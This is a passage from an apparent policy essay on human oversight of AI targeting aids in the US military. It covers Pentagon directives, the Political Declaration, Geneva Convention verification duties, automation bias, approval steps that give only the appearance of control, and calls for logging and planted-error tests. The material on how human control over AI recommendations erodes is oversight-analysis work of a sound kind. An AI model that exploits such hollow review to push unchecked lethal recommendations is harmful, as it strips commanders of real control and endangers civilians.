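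These requirements would suit a decision-support system well, but they apply to weapon systems. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator. A recognition program built into a missile launcher can therefore fall under the directive, while the same program on a headquarters computer may not, even if it supplies the launcher's coordinates. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

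The Pentagon wants changes too, partly for other reasons. Under Secretary Emil Michael told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the enemy's capabilities and the lessons of the war with Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. No new version appears to have been publicly reported by December 2026. Congress has separately required the Pentagon to report any waiver under the directive within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

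### Speed in the strategy, caution in the declaration

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 prioritizes speed. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes the strategy's aim as an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around current AI. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. He also wanted new commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. A month is long enough to run the experiment with planted errors, but hardly long enough to find problems, change the display, retrain the staff and test again.

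Military doctrine is moving in the same direction. An April 2026 revision describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

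The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, explicitly covers decision-support systems. It calls for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and methods that auditors can examine. It also calls for personnel to understand a system well enough to judge its output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. These measures include several of the remedies above, but the declaration is not legally binding and sets no minimum review time or acceptable error rate.

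### The legal duty to verify

Binding law applies to a strike that software recommends. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and to take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

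Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo apply these duties to advisory software in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025). They argue that the speed and scale of AI-supported targeting, combined with automation bias, can weaken the human judgement that precautions depend on. A commander who accepts a recommendation still has to verify the target, and that duty begins in planning.

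How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible", meaning what is practicable at the time, including military considerations. Ten minutes of checking may be impossible while a launcher is firing at a town, but it is much easier to manage for a building that has been on a target list for months. A headquarters could also make checking impracticable itself, for example by generating more targets than its staff can examine. Dorsey and Bo's reasoning suggests that such a backlog should not count as an excuse. Neither their article nor the treaty says how many minutes are required, and courts have not settled the question for this kind of software.

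The argument also supports using software. If a program can compare images and flag a new wall between a school and a naval base, using it may be one of the feasible precautions.

### "The approval button alone"

At *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

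Bode (2025) also argues, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, that a human at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, because the people who prepared the data and designed the system have already shaped the decision. The experiments on wrong advice support this concern, but they don't show how often it happens in a real headquarters. Logs of approval times and rejections would help. If the median approval takes four seconds and reviewers never reject anything, even when testers plant errors, the approval step is little evidence of human control.

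Mysyshyn called for tests of bias, reliability and civilian protection, and of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that statistical AI can react strongly to small changes in its input and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct its recommendation later. It is therefore important to save the input, the model version and the user's actions when the system makes a recommendation.

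Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how much, if at all, the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Its ability to check them seems to have shrunk. Military Times reports that the department's inspector general found in May that the civilian-harm programme had lost staff and the money for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Unless a command checks the accuracy of its strikes, it cannot tell whether any of the remedies reduce wrong strikes.

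Criticism has continued since the hearing. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials, saying the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of governance, possibly leading to faulty operations. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the 2027 defence bill.

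### When delay costs lives

The commission opened its hearing with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A map would not have shown Ellison that panic. But if the men had been attackers, some of his soldiers could have been killed because he paused.

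Officials make this case most clearly for defence against drones and missiles. Hegseth's memo of 28 September tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo concerns equipment approvals and does not change the rules for using the equipment. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he reissued it in November. Michael gave the Senate the example of an interceptor that has to hit a missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, which is too soon for an analyst to spend ten minutes on the decision.

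For targets chosen by a staff, whether a check saves lives overall depends on the target. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a suspected rocket launcher is really a lorry carrying four civilians, and a five-minute check lowers that chance to 3%. On average, the check saves 0.28 civilian lives (0.07 × 4). Suppose also that a real launcher has a 10% chance of firing during those five minutes and would kill five people. Since there is a 90% chance that the launcher is real, waiting leads to 0.45 deaths on average (0.9 × 0.1 × 5), more than the check prevents. If the launcher has just fired and needs half an hour to reload, waiting five minutes adds almost no risk and the check is clearly worthwhile. The law does not let a commander decide by such a sum alone, but the example shows why the same review time cannot suit every target.

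Not all senior officers put speed first. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but that people needed confidence it would "deliver violence only where we intend", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Preparation can also ease the conflict between speed and checking. A staff that checks its building records and trains with planted errors before a war needs less time for each decision during it, and can save its slowest checks for targets that will not move.
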